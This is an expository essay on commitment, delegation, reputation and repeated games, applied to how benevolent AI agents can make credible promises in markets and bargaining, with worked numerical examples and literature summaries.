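The agent doesn't have to refuse idle recipients every time. If it always helps workers and helps idle recipients with probability *h*, a recipient gets 3 from working and 2 + 2*h* from idling, so working is still better whenever *h* is below one half. This leniency is valuable when some recipients can't work. Suppose a share *f* of them can't, and they have the same payoffs as those who choose not to. Helping only workers gives an average total of 8 − 5*f*, and *f* must be below 20% for this to beat always helping. With *h* = 0.4, the average is 8 − 3.4*f*, and the conditional policy is better until *f* reaches about 29%.

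According to Sescon, the usual remedies are close to Buchanan's own. The helper can announce in advance that assistance will stop if the recipient breaks certain rules, or hand the decision to someone instructed to follow such a policy. A helper may need these remedies because, as *Altruism and Strategic Courage: Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* concludes from a formal model, more altruistic Samaritans are less likely to hold firm. So a designer who makes an agent more caring may also make it easier to exploit, unless the designer also commits the agent to a policy in advance.

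Sescon adds that the dilemma depends on the kind of help. A farm household that receives more food than it lacks may cut its work from four hours to two, while one with spare land that receives a tractor and training may raise it to eight. These hours are illustrative, but in Sescon's data on Philippine households, gifts and transfers were associated with less work overall and with more work among people who already worked a lot. If the agent can offer help that is worth more to those who work, it may not need to threaten anything.

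### When good preferences are enough

Gary Becker, another economist, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion a year before Buchanan. *The Rotten Kid Theorem* (Bergstrom, 2005) sets out Becker's argument that if a household head cares about everyone and gives them money after they have acted, even a selfish child will do whatever maximises the family's income.

Suppose the family's income is 100 and the head always splits it evenly with one child. The child could gain 10 by doing something that costs the head 20. Family income would fall to 90 and the child's share from 50 to 45, so the child doesn't do it. The head hasn't committed to anything and splits the income as it prefers after the child has acted.

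Bergstrom's proof assumes that people care only about money, that each member's share rises with the family's income, and that the head is rich enough to be giving something to everyone. The second assumption rules out a head who maximises the sum of payoffs. Such a head doesn't care who has the money, so the child's share need not rise with the family's income.

The third assumption fails in the Samaritan's dilemma. Suppose the payoffs are money and the agent can also give cash, which it uses to make the payoffs as equal as possible. If the recipient works, the agent has 5 and the recipient has 3, so the agent gives 1 and both end up with 4. If the recipient idles, the recipient already has 4 and the agent has only 3, and the agent can't take money back. The recipient gets 4 either way, so it has no particular reason to work. If the agent could take back half a unit, idling would pay only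 3.5 and the recipient would work.

Bergstrom also gives the most general condition under which the theorem holds. Each child's payoff must have the form *A*(*a*)*x* + *B*(*a*), where *x* is the money that child spends and *a* is the list of everyone's actions. *B* can differ between children, but *A* must be the same for all. A child's actions can then change how much a unit of money adds to payoffs, but only by the same amount for every child.

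This condition often fails. If a child enjoys money more when it has free time, it can take too much free time and get a larger gift. Bergstrom reports that the theorem also fails when people can choose between spending now and later, or face all-or-nothing choices such as whether to move house.

Dijkstra (2007), in *Samaritan versus rotten kid*, works out when a benevolent player should move first and when it should move last. If it sets its contribution first, it gets its ideal outcome when the other players' actions, on balance, affect only their own payoffs. If it moves last, it gets that outcome when the others can't manipulate how much it must give up to raise their payoffs by one unit. Dijkstra applies this to governments, which need commitment in Buchanan's setting but can decide as they go in Becker's.

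An AI agent's options depend on whether it can redistribute the gains after everyone has acted. A purchasing agent that shares out savings among suppliers may be able to, but an agent that can only approve or refuse a request usually can't. In the table above, setting the contribution first doesn't work either, because idleness lowers the agent's payoff by 2 as well as changing the recipient's own payoff, so the agent has to commit to a conditional policy.

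### Handing the choice to an agent with other aims

One way to commit is strategic delegation, in which a principal hands the choice to an agent whose aims differ from its own. Schelling's examples include extortionists who hire thugs and sadists. The victims believe the threat because they know the thug would carry it out, even if doing so would no longer benefit the extortionist.

Delegation can also serve kinder purposes. A designer who wants the highest total payoff in the Samaritan's dilemma can build an agent that maximises that total minus a penalty of 5 whenever it helps an idle recipient. After idleness, this agent scores 2 by helping and 3 by refusing, so it refuses. Any penalty above 4 would have the same effect. The recipient works, so the agent never incurs the penalty and the total is 8. The best objective to give an agent can therefore differ from the designer's own measure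 of welfare.

John Vickers (1985) applied the idea to firms, as did Fershtman and Judd's *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987). Take the two firms from the earlier example, which sell the same good. Suppose one owner pays its manager a tiny fraction of a score equal to the firm's profit plus 1,000 per unit sold. That manager sells 2,000 units, and the owner earns 2 million, as if it had committed to that quantity directly.

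If both owners do this, each one's best bonus is 800 per unit. Each firm then sells 1,600 units and earns 1.28 million, less than the 1.78 million it would have earned if neither had offered a bonus. Buyers' gain rises from 3.56 million to 5.12 million. Fershtman and Judd find the opposite effect when firms with differentiated products compete on price. Owners then reward managers for less than the full profit from extra sales, which leads the managers to charge more. So when everyone delegates, the effect on outsiders depends on the market.

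Some evidence suggests that people use software agents this way. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews experiments in which people let autonomous agents play for them. Delegation seems to work as a commitment because participants can't change course or react emotionally once they see what the others are doing. But the review also cites studies in which delegation led to more selfish behaviour and even cheating.

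Delegation binds an owner only if they can't take the decision back. If the owner of the strict agent can overrule it, an idle recipient will appeal to the owner, who would rather help. The recipient also has to know the agent's aims, just as a bonus for managers can affect a rival's output only if the rival knows about it.

### What the counterpart can observe

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, trace both requirements, irreversibility and reliable observation, to Schelling. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argues that even slight errors in observation eliminate the leader's advantage.

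In the quality game, the seller earns 2 from good service and 3 from bad service if the customer buys. Suppose the seller chooses its service irrevocably, and the customer then sees a report that is wrong 1% of the time. If the seller always chose good service in equilibrium, the customer would be certain of good service, so they would dismiss a bad report as an error and buy anyway. The seller could then switch to bad service, keep the customer and earn 3, so this can't be an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium without randomising, the seller gives bad service and the customer doesn't buy, just as if they had seen no report.

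Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that this depends on leaving out equilibria in which players randomise. In one such equilibrium of the quality game, the seller gives good service 99% of the time. Customers always buy after a good report and buy about 49% of the time after a bad one. After a bad report, the customer thinks good and bad service are equally likely, and the lost sales are just enough to deter the seller from switching to bad service. The payoffs are about (1.99, 1.98), almost as high as with perfect observation. Van Damme and Hurkens prove that the games Bagwell analysed always have such an equilibrium, and that one theory of how players choose between equilibria selects it.

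That equilibrium isn't the only one, however. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computes three equilibria for Bagwell's own example when the signal is 99% accurate. The leader takes the committed action almost always in the first, almost never in the second, and never in the third. The first, which is the favourable one, disappears once accuracy falls below 75%. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, show that in generic games with more than two players, small errors in observing commitments leave at least one of the original outcomes nearly intact.

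Huck and Müller tested the disagreement on 120 economics students, with 20 pairs for each of three signals: one perfect, one wrong 1% of the time and one wrong 10% of the time. Committing raised the leader's payoff from 3.20 to 4.80 if the follower went along, and lowered the follower's from 4.80 to 2.40. Over five rounds, the number of leaders who chose the committed action rose from 13 to 19 with 1% errors and from 7 to 14 with 10% errors. With a perfect signal it fell from 15 to 14, which Huck and Müller attributed partly to boredom. The results favour van Damme and Hurkens, although these followers, unlike many real customers, learned the leader's true choice after every round.

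Even perfect information about the leader's action may not help if followers must give something up to get it. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, if observing the leader reduces a follower's payoff even slightly, the players end up with the same payoffs as if observation were impossible. If everyone trusts the leader, nobody checks, so the leader can do as it likes. This result assumes that players are fully rational, and commitment regains its value if the model allows for some errors in their choices.

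A small checking cost does less harm in the quality game. If checking costs 0.01, there is an equilibrium in which the seller gives good service 99% of the time, half the customers check, and the other half buy without checking. The seller then earns an average of 2 from bad service, the same as from good service. A designer who wants customers to rely on a policy should still make checking free, because the equilibrium in which nobody buys still exists.

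Randomised policies are harder to observe than fixed ones. A customer needs roughly 100 past deliveries to estimate the rate of good service to within ten percentage points, so customers can only come to believe the policy from a record of past conduct. Some conduct leaves no record. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) studies leaders for whom only some aspects of behaviour are visible. For instance, a seller whose delivery times are public but whose repair quality isn't can commit to the delivery times, but customers have to assume that it will choose the repair quality in its own interest.

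### Committing to only part of a policy

A leader may also be able to rule out some actions without settling on one. In *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2022), the leader publicly picks one set of actions from a given list. It later chooses an action from that set at the same time as the follower chooses.

In one of their examples, two firms choose how much to produce. Without commitment, each produces 0.45 and earns 0.124. Now suppose the leader must commit to producing either between 1/8 and 1/3 or outside that range. If it commits to staying outside, the follower may produce a lot because it expects the leader to produce only 1/8. The leader's best response is then to produce 1/8, which earns it 0.024. To avoid this, the leader commits to the range between 1/8 and 1/3, produces 1/3 and earns 0.081, about a third less than without any commitment.

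This is one of two equilibria, and in the other the leader still earns 0.124. Bizzotto and colleagues also identify two safeguards. The leader can't earn less than its worst equilibrium payoff from the game without commitment if it is free not to commit, or if the list divides its actions into unbroken ranges. A designer can usually provide the first safeguard by not forcing the agent to make a partial promise.

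A coarse list of possible commitments can also lead to higher total welfare than full commitment. In the same market, a leader who can commit to any quantity produces 1 and earns 0.4, and buyers gain 0.5. If it can commit only to "less than 1.5" or "at least 1.5", it chooses the second, produces 1.5 and earns 0.15, while buyers gain 1.125. Total welfare rises from 0.9 to 1.275, compared with 0.66 when neither firm commits. Buyers benefit at the expense of some firms, since the rival produces nothing in both cases with commitment. A platform can therefore influence welfare by choosing which promises its users can register.

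### What an AI agent can offer

Software can commit in ways that people can't, because others can read its code. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes a 2010 proposal by Kalai and colleagues that players commit to actions that depend on each other's commitments. Programs can do this directly by reading each other's code.

Moshe Tennenholtz called the result a program equilibrium in 2004. Each player submits a program, and the programs read each other's code before acting. If both players submit the program "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise defect", each gets 2. A player who switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching, even though the prisoner's dilemma is played only once.

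Comparing text is fragile because an extra space is enough to end cooperation. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a sturdier program in 2019. It cooperates with a small probability *ε*, and otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies what that program does. The random chance of cooperating keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. Against this program, a counterpart that cooperates with probability *c* gets 1 + 2*ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)*c*. With *ε* = 0.05, a counterpart that always defects gets 1.1 and one that always cooperates gets 2.

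*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* objects that requiring agents to reveal their source code may be impractical, and that different agents' commitments may be incompatible. Another difficulty is that the behaviour of agents built on language models depends mostly on billions of numerical weights, and a counterpart can't read a policy from those. A designer can instead put the promise in a short ordinary program around the model. For example, the program could issue a refund whenever a parcel is late, whatever the model writes to the customer.

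The counterpart also needs to know that this program is the one in use. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) describes a cryptographic tool that can help, the commit-then-prove scheme. The leader irrevocably commits to some secret information, such as its policy, and can later prove statements about it without revealing the rest. A buyer's agent could prove that it pays every supplier by the same rule while keeping its maximum price secret. The proof covers only the information put into it, so it can't show that a parcel reported as late was really late.

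Private information can prevent a deal even when both sides keep their promises. Suppose a buyer values a part at 10, and the supplier's cost is 2 or 8 with equal probability. The buyer's best single offer is 2, which only the low-cost supplier accepts, so the buyer earns 4 on average. An offer of 8 would always be accepted but would earn the buyer only 2. The high-cost supplier could reveal its cost, but unless a commitment prevents it, the buyer will then offer exactly 8 and the supplier will gain nothing.

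In 2023, Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton proposed conditional disclosure for such cases. An agent reveals verified private information only to a counterpart whose program commits it to use the information in an agreed way. Here the buyer's program could promise to pay 0.5 above any verified cost. Both kinds of supplier would then disclose their costs and earn 0.5 instead of nothing. The buyer would average 4.5 instead of 4, and every worthwhile sale would go ahead. The cost must be verifiable, or every supplier would claim that it was 8. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, under certain conditions, agents that can disclose conditionally can reach fully efficient outcomes without a mediator.

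The weak point of all these methods is that companies update their models and operators can change an agent's instructions at any time, so a counterpart who inspects an agent today may be dealing with a different one next week. Freezing the agent permanently would be dangerous, because its owner has to be able to correct it. Commitment only requires the leader to keep to its policy once the counterpart has responded, so an operator can run each customer's order under the version in force when the customer placed it, and apply updates only to new orders.

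A deposit can back up such a promise. In the quality game, a selfish seller gains 1 per sale by breaking the promise, so it will keep the promise if breaking it would forfeit more than 1. A benevolent agent is harder to bind with a deposit. In the Samaritan's dilemma, an agent that maximises the sum of payoffs gains 4 by helping an idle recipient. If the forfeited deposit goes to the recipient, the sum doesn't change, so a deposit of any size has no effect on the agent. To bind the agent, the deposit must exceed 4 and go to someone whose payoff the agent doesn't count.

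### When both sides commit

Better commitment devices help a single leader, but the counterpart may have them too. If the first side to commit gets the better deal, both sides have a reason to hurry. Daniel Kokotajlo named this the commitment races problem in 2019. An agent may bind itself before it has learned much about the other side, or even thought its commitment through.

Suppose two agents divide 10 units. If neither has committed to a demand, they split the units evenly. If only one has committed to demanding 8, it gets 8 and the other accepts 2. If both have committed to 8, the deal fails and both get 0. When the other agent commits with probability *p*, an agent expects 8(1 − *p*) from committing and 5(1 − *p*) + 2*p* from waiting, so committing is better whenever *p* is below 0.6. In the symmetric equilibrium, each agent commits 60% of the time, 36% of deals fail, and each agent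 averages 3.2 instead of the 5 it would get if neither committed.

An agent that never looks at the other's commitments can't be influenced by them, so both may prefer not to look, and then neither learns in time that their commitments conflict. An agent that simply maximises the sum of both payoffs doesn't help much either, because it will always settle for 2, which gives the other side an incentive to demand 8.

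With a conditional policy, the agent can remove the other side's reason to demand more than an even split without refusing every such demand. If the agent accepts a demand for 8 only 60% of the time, the demand earns 4.8 on average, which is less than an even split. It could accept a demand for 6 80% of the time, since that demand might only reflect a different idea of fairness. This works only if the other side learns of the policy before committing to a demand. If it has already committed to demanding 8, 40% of those deals still fail.

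In 2021, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a way to reduce the damage, which they call a safe Pareto improvement. The owners change what their agents do so that everyone ends up at least as well off as before, however the original bargaining would have gone. In the example, the owners could agree that when both agents demand 8, each gets 2 and they abandon the rest, instead of losing everything. The owners don't need to predict how often both agents will demand 8, or agree on who deserves what in the original dispute.

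The agents must keep bargaining exactly as if a clash still gave them 0, which raises each one's average from 3.2 to 3.92. If they take into account that a clash now gives each of them 2, demanding 8 is never worse than waiting and usually better, so both always demand 8 and each gets 2. The instruction to ignore the change therefore has to be binding and visible to the other side. An owner who secretly broke it could have its agent demand 8 every time and average 4.4, leaving the other side with 2.

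## Reputation in place of a binding commitment

A leader that can't bind itself can still act as if it were bound and use its record to persuade others. Game theorists took some time to explain why this should work. In 1978, Reinhard Selten described a game in which a standard argument implies that this can't work.

### The chain store paradox

A chain has shops in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival stays out, it gets 1 and the chain gets 5. If it enters, the chain can either share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which gives each of them 0. Each rival sees what happened in the earlier towns.

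The chain would like a reputation for price wars, but in the last town it has nobody left to deter, so it will share the market and the last rival will enter. A price war in the 19th town can't change that, so the chain has no reason to fight there either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so all 20 rivals enter and the chain earns 40. If it threatened to fight in the first 17 towns and those rivals believed it, it would earn 91.

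The argument is hard to accept as a prediction. In *Lecture 9*, Wolitzky (2024) imagines 1,000 rivals. The first 100 have all entered and met a price war, yet according to the theory, the 101st should still enter.

In 1982 David Kreps, Robert Wilson, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts resolved the paradox by making rivals slightly unsure how the chain will behave. Suppose the rivals think there is a 1% chance that this chain always fights. Game theorists call a player that follows one fixed policy a commitment type. An ordinary chain now has a reason to imitate this type, since sharing a market would reveal that the chain is ordinary. With Selten's payoffs, a rival with *n* towns left to play, including its own, stays out if it thinks the probability of the commitment type is above (½)ⁿ. At 1%, this holds while at least seven towns are left, so the first 14 rivals stay out and an ordinary chain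 earns 82 on average. With 1,000 towns, the first 994 would stay out.

This result depends on which unusual type the rivals consider possible. A small chance that the chain always shares would change nothing. In 1986 Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin showed that a theorist who picks the right type can support almost any outcome that the players prefer to the one-shot equilibrium. A designer needs a result that holds whatever other types the counterparts consider possible.

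### How many refusals a good seller faces

Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, found that reputation can take the place of a binding commitment when a long-lived player meets a series of counterparts that each play once. They put an upper limit on how often the counterparts can fail to give the intended response, rather than working out what happens in equilibrium.

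In the quality game, a customer buys if good service is at least 50% likely. Let *μ* be the probability customers assign to the seller being a commitment type that always serves well. Let *q* be the probability they assign to good service on the next order, from either type of seller. The commitment type serves well for certain, so when the service does turn out to be good, Bayes' rule gives

new *μ* = *μ* / *q*.

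Since *q* is never above 1, *μ* never falls while the seller serves well. A customer refuses only if *q* is at most one half, so each refusal followed by visible good service at least doubles *μ*. If *μ* starts at 0.01, six doublings raise it to 0.64, and a seventh would raise it to 1.28, which is impossible for a probability. A seller who always serves well therefore faces at most six refusals, however long it trades. In general, the limit is ln *μ* / ln *q*, where *μ* is the starting value and *q* is the threshold for buying. Here it is ln 0.01 / ln 0.5 = 6.6.

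To turn this count into a payoff, suppose the seller has a discount factor of 0.99, so each order matters 0.99 times as much to it as the one before. In the worst case, all six refusals come first. The seller earns 0 on those orders and 2 on every later one, for a weighted average of 2 × 0.99⁶ ≈ 1.88. An ordinary seller can always behave this way, so it can't average less than 1.88 in any equilibrium. Manea (2016) gives the general derivation in *Reputation*.

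| Starting *μ* | Most refusals | Guarantee at 0.9 | Guarantee at 0.99 | Guarantee at 0.999 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 3 | 1.46 | 1.94 | 1.99 |
| 0.01 | 6 | 1.06 | 1.88 | 1.99 |
| 0.0001 | 13 | 0.51 | 1.76 | 1.97 |
| 0.000001 | 19 | 0.27 | 1.65 | 1.96 |

A patient seller can start with almost no reputation. An impatient seller's guaranteed payoff can fall below the payoff of 1 that it could earn from bad service.

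Other types don't weaken the bound. Suppose customers think the seller will probably serve the first 50 orders well and then start cheating. The 51st customer refuses, which counts as one of the six refusals, but the service is good anyway, so customers can rule that possibility out.

For a benevolent leader, the number of refusals is more useful than the payoff guarantee. The guarantee protects the seller, but it doesn't imply that an ordinary seller always serves well in equilibrium. An agent built to serve well every time is the commitment type, and customers only need to learn this. Each refusal lowers the total payoff on an order from 4 to 1, so six refusals reduce the total across orders by at most 18.

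Policies with chance moves are harder to establish. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, analyse a game with the same seller payoffs and the same 50% threshold. They measure customers' prediction errors by relative entropy, which grows as the predicted probabilities move away from the true ones. On average, these errors add up to no more than −ln *μ*, which is 4.6 when *μ* starts at 0.01. If the seller always serves well, customers refuse only when their error is at least 0.69, so there can again be at most six refusals. If it serves well two thirds of the time, they can refuse with an error of only 0.057, which allows up to 81 refusals on average. The more generous policy is therefore easier to establish here. Serving well two thirds of the time earns 2.33 per order from customers who trust the policy, but at a discount factor of 0.99 the seller's guarantee is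 only about 0.71.

Poor information has the same effect. If the seller always serves well but customers see only reports that are right two thirds of the time, the limit is again 81.

### When only buyers see the quality

The count of six assumes that people see how the seller behaves even when a customer refuses to buy. This is reasonable for an internet provider whose network speed anyone can measure, but often only buyers find out the quality.

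Mailath and Samuelson illustrate the problem with a purchase game that goes back to Levine and Fudenberg. If a customer doesn't buy, the customer and the seller both get 0. If the customer buys, good service gives each of them 1, while bad service gives the seller 2 and the customer −1. If the first customer expects bad service and stays away, nobody learns anything, so the second customer has the same beliefs and stays away too. The game therefore has an equilibrium in which nobody ever buys, even if the seller would have served every customer well.

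A seller in this position can offer discounts to produce evidence of how it serves customers. In the quality game, a discount of 1 makes buying at least as good as not buying, even for a customer who is certain of bad service. At most six customers would need the discount, provided that later customers can see how those orders went. Free samples and public tests also provide such evidence.

### Patient counterparts

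Suppose a supplier has served a business customer well for a year of trial orders. Its policy may be to serve well always, or only until the customer signs an exclusive contract. Both policies produce the same record up to the signing, so the customer can't tell from the trial which one it faces. A one-time buyer doesn't face this problem, because any later change in the supplier's conduct affects somebody else.

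In *Reputation and Equilibrium Characterization in Repeated Games with Conflicting Interests*, Schmidt (1993) constructs an equilibrium based on such a fear. The leader would get 10 per round if the counterpart always gave its best response. The leader does its part in every round, as the counterpart expects, but the counterpart gives a worse response in every twentieth round, which lowers the leader's average to 9.5. It does this because there is a 10% chance that the leader is a type that would forever punish any departure from this pattern.

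The loss in this example is small, but Schmidt shows that patience alone can't rule out such losses. Apart from trivial cases, the full guarantee holds only in games of "conflicting interests", where the leader's favourite commitment limits the counterpart to its minimax payoff, the lowest payoff the leader can force on it, so the counterpart has nothing worse to fear. Even in these games, the leader must be sufficiently more patient than the counterpart.

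The chain store meets this condition, because a rival that is certain to face a price war gets what it could always get by staying out. The seller who always serves well doesn't meet it, because the customer gets 2 but could secure only 1 by staying away, and so has something to lose. The theorem is therefore more useful to leaders who threaten than to generous ones.

Shared interests don't solve the problem when both sides are patient and building reputations. Wolitzky describes a 1997 result by Martin Cripps and Jonathan Thomas about a game in which both players get 1 if they both choose a certain option and 0 otherwise. If each thinks there is a small chance that the other is committed to that option, and both are very patient, there is still an equilibrium in which their average payoffs are close to 0.

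According to Wolitzky, noise in what the players observe can restore the guarantee against a patient counterpart if the leader is much more patient than the counterpart. Errors occasionally trigger each reaction in the leader's policy, so the counterpart learns the whole policy. An AI agent could deliberately provide this evidence by letting a customer test it in a simulated contract, provided the customer can check that the same agent will handle the real contract.

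### Reputations that fade

Noise also limits how long a reputation can last. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) prove in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that when reports of conduct are noisy, an ordinary seller can't keep a reputation forever for behaviour that wouldn't be an equilibrium in a single round. Good service in the quality game is an example of such behaviour.

A seller with a very good reputation loses little by cheating occasionally. Suppose reports are right 90% of the time, and customers are 99.99% sure that the seller always serves well rather than always badly. One bad report lowers their confidence only to 99.91%, and they keep buying. An ordinary seller can therefore gain 1 by cheating now and then, while losing almost nothing. But the extra bad reports accumulate, and customers eventually work out what kind of seller they face.

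This is consistent with Levine and Fudenberg's bound, which concerns the seller's average payoff calculated at the start. At a discount factor of 0.99, the first 300 orders make up 95% of that average, and the reputation may fade only later. Cripps and colleagues note that the distant future matters to a social planner who cares about all customers, including late ones. It should matter to a benevolent designer for the same reason.

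The theorem applies to sellers who respond to incentives. An agent with a fixed policy of good service won't start cheating when cheating becomes profitable, so its reputation can last. But if an operator keeps retraining the agent to raise profits, the agent responds to incentives as an ordinary seller does, and it may well learn to cheat.

Reputations last longer when customers suspect that the seller may have changed. Wolitzky reports a 2012 result by Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson for sellers whose type is occasionally redrawn. If the type is redrawn with probability 1% before each order and *μ* starts at 0.01, the seller has at every point the guarantee that goes with a starting *μ* of 0.0001, which is 1.76 in the table above at a discount factor of 0.99.

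Too much change can also undermine reputation. *Lecture 10* (Wolitzky, 2024) describes a model by Mailath and Samuelson in which a firm is either competent or inept, and customers see only the quality of past products. If firms are never replaced, a competent firm's reputation becomes so secure that it could safely stop trying, and the equilibrium with high effort breaks down. If every firm is replaced in every period, past quality carries no information and nobody makes an effort. If only some firms are replaced each period, and effort costs them little enough, there is an equilibrium in which competent firms always work hard.

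### When looking good destroys trade

In the cases so far, a seller earns a good reputation by serving customers well. In *Bad Reputation*, Ely and Välimäki (2003) describe a market in which the seller's wish to look good destroys all the gains from trade.

In Wolitzky's account of their model, motorists arrive one at a time and decide whether to hire a mechanic. Half of the cars need a tune-up and half need a new engine, and only the mechanic can tell which. A good mechanic has the same payoffs as the motorist, so it is a benevolent leader. A bad one always replaces the engine. Motorists see the mechanic's past repairs, but not whether the cars needed them.

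Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to a motorist, the wrong one −2 and no repair 0, and that motorists initially think there is a 1% chance that the mechanic is bad. An honest mechanic replaces half of the engines and a bad one replaces all of them, so each replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad. Motorists stop hiring the mechanic when that probability reaches 67%, and eight replacements in a row raise it to 72%.

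Suppose a good mechanic has replaced seven engines in a row and the eighth car also needs a new engine. Replacing the engine earns 1 now and nothing afterwards. A tune-up earns −2 now but proves that the mechanic is good, since a bad one never does tune-ups. If motorists always hire a mechanic they know to be good, the average payoffs at a discount factor of 0.99 are 0.01 for the honest replacement and 0.97 for the tune-up.

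The eighth motorist foresees that a good mechanic will do a tune-up whatever the car needs. Such a repair is worth −0.5 on average, so the motorist stays away. A seventh engine replacement would then end the mechanic's career, so a good mechanic would also give the seventh motorist a tune-up regardless, and that motorist stays away too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier motorist, back to the first. Nobody ever hires the mechanic, even though he is 99% certain to be good and wants what the motorists want, and even though an honest mechanic would meet eight bad engines in a row only once in 256 times.

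Patience is harmful here. With these payoffs, trade collapses when the discount factor is above 0.75. A less patient mechanic wouldn't sacrifice a customer to protect its reputation. If motorists don't always hire a mechanic they know to be good, some trade may survive, but the good mechanic's payoff still approaches zero as the mechanic becomes more patient.

Ely and Välimäki show that such losses can be avoided when all parties have long-run aims, for example if the motorists come back. It also helps if motorists believe that the mechanic may always do the right repair, regardless of reputation, but that belief has to be strong. With the payoffs above, a one-third chance of such a mechanic is enough to keep motorists hiring. A tiny chance helps only if a bad mechanic is far less likely still.

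A benevolent agent that recommends costly repairs or medical tests could face the same problem. Its designer should not reward it for its ratings, and should let customers check afterwards whether its recommendations were right.

### What carries an AI agent's reputation

These results assume that customers know whose record they are looking at, which is often unclear with AI agents. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) notes that agents enter markets with "no reputation to lose" and that people can copy or repurpose them at will. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) points out that an agent can also outlive the model version or computer it runs on. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists two related threats: an agent that runs an altered model, and an owner who denies responsibility for what the agent did.

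An operator who updates an agent should keep its identity and announce the change. Suppose customers are 90% sure that the current version always serves well. They think there is a 50% chance that the update replaced its policy with an unknown one, which they give the usual 1% chance of always serving well. Their confidence then falls to about 46%. This can double only once, so the new version faces at most one refusal, whereas under a new name it could face six. If operators change models secretly, customers have to allow for a change before every order, and even an honest agent's record loses much of its value.

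If 1,000 copies of a seller's agent each start with a separate record, they could face 6,000 refusals in total, but with one shared record they would face at most six. Sharing a record makes sense when the copies behave alike. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents built on the same model independently gave a code branch the same name. When copies behave alike, one copy's failure is also evidence against the others. Copies with different instructions or tools may behave differently, so a useful record would include those details as well as the model's name.

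A cheating agent may also drop its identity and start again. In the quality game, cheating on a normal order gains 1. If a restart under a new name then leads to six refusals, the seller loses nearly 12, so it doesn't cheat. But customers may trust a reputable seller with much larger orders. On an order 20 times the usual size, cheating gains 20, which is more than the seller loses by restarting. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model this tension in *Tempting the Agent*, where a better and longer record attracts more business, which increases both what the agent would lose by cheating and what it could steal.

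Gatta and colleagues consider adding a deposit. In the example, a deposit of 9 would be enough to make cheating on the large order unprofitable. They point out that deposits also make honest work more expensive, which can affect how much effort an agent puts into it. Making newcomers wait longer for trust would also deter restarts, but it would delay honest newcomers as well.

Some developers are already building shared records for agents. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes three public registries on a blockchain, for agents' identities, feedback from clients, and independent checks of their work. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the identity and feedback registries on three blockchains, from their launch in early 2026 until 13 May. The registry for independent checks was not yet in use.

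| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid feedback left after removing the fakes | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of manipulating a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

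A good review is evidence only if a bad seller is less likely to have it. When anyone can fake one for a few cents, it shouldn't raise *μ*, and the limit on refusals no longer applies. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the feedback registry can't work as a trust signal in its current form. The scores aren't comparable with one another, a single entry can shift an agent's average, and few entries refer to a transaction that anyone can verify.

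The identities are also tokens that their owners can transfer. In the market for brand names that Wolitzky describes, some inept newcomers buy excellent reputations and deplete them. Customers should therefore treat a change of owner at least as cautiously as a change of model.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tying every agent to a verified person or organisation. Readers can then disregard 500 glowing reviews that all come from one owner's agents. An owner who has to answer for past agents also gains less from giving the next one a new name. But *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) finds that no current standard can guarantee that two agents are really separate. Methods that prove someone is a unique human don't work for software that anyone can duplicate for almost nothing. The paper suggests basing uniqueness on model fingerprints, operator statements or deposits, and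 calls for a way to enforce it without relying on a central registrar.

Even an accurate record helps only if counterparts use it well, and AI counterparts vary in this. Anthropic had models make 10 to 15 decisions based on reports from four sources, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted the honest sources, but nobody warned the models that a source might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. A designer can't assume that every AI customer will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, so an honest agent may face more than six refusals.

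## Repeated games: policies that make the other's gain a common gain

Two agents that keep dealing with each other can respond to how they have treated each other, and not only to how they have treated other people, which is all a one-time customer can look up about a seller. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a leader can cooperate if its counterpart cooperated in the previous round and defect if it didn't. This can make cooperation a best response for the counterpart, even if neither player sees the other's move in advance.

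Most research on this subject uses a prisoner's dilemma with slightly different payoffs from the one above. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

### The folk theorem

According to the folk theorem, the basic result about repeated games, two players who are patient enough can sustain any pair of average payoffs in equilibrium, provided some pattern of play produces those payoffs and each player's average is above its minimax payoff. Each player sticks to the pattern because the other would punish any departure from it.

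In this prisoner's dilemma the minimax payoff is 1, because a player who defects always gets at least that. Suppose both players cooperate until someone defects, and then both defect forever. A player who defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round. With a discount factor of *δ*, that is an average of 5 − 4*δ*, which is less than the 3 from continued cooperation when *δ* is above 1/2. The discount factor can also stand for the probability of another round, in which case *δ* = 1/2 means the players meet twice on average.

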